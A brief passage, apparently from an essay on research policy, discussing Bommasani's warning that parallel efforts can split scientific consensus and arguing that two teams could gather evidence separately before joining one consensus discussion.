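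In a footnote, Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can harm consensus by splitting it, which would count against commissioning two teams. But Bommasani also treats gathering the evidence and forming a consensus as separate tasks. Two teams could gather the evidence separately, publish their findings, and only then join a single discussion about what researchers agree on.
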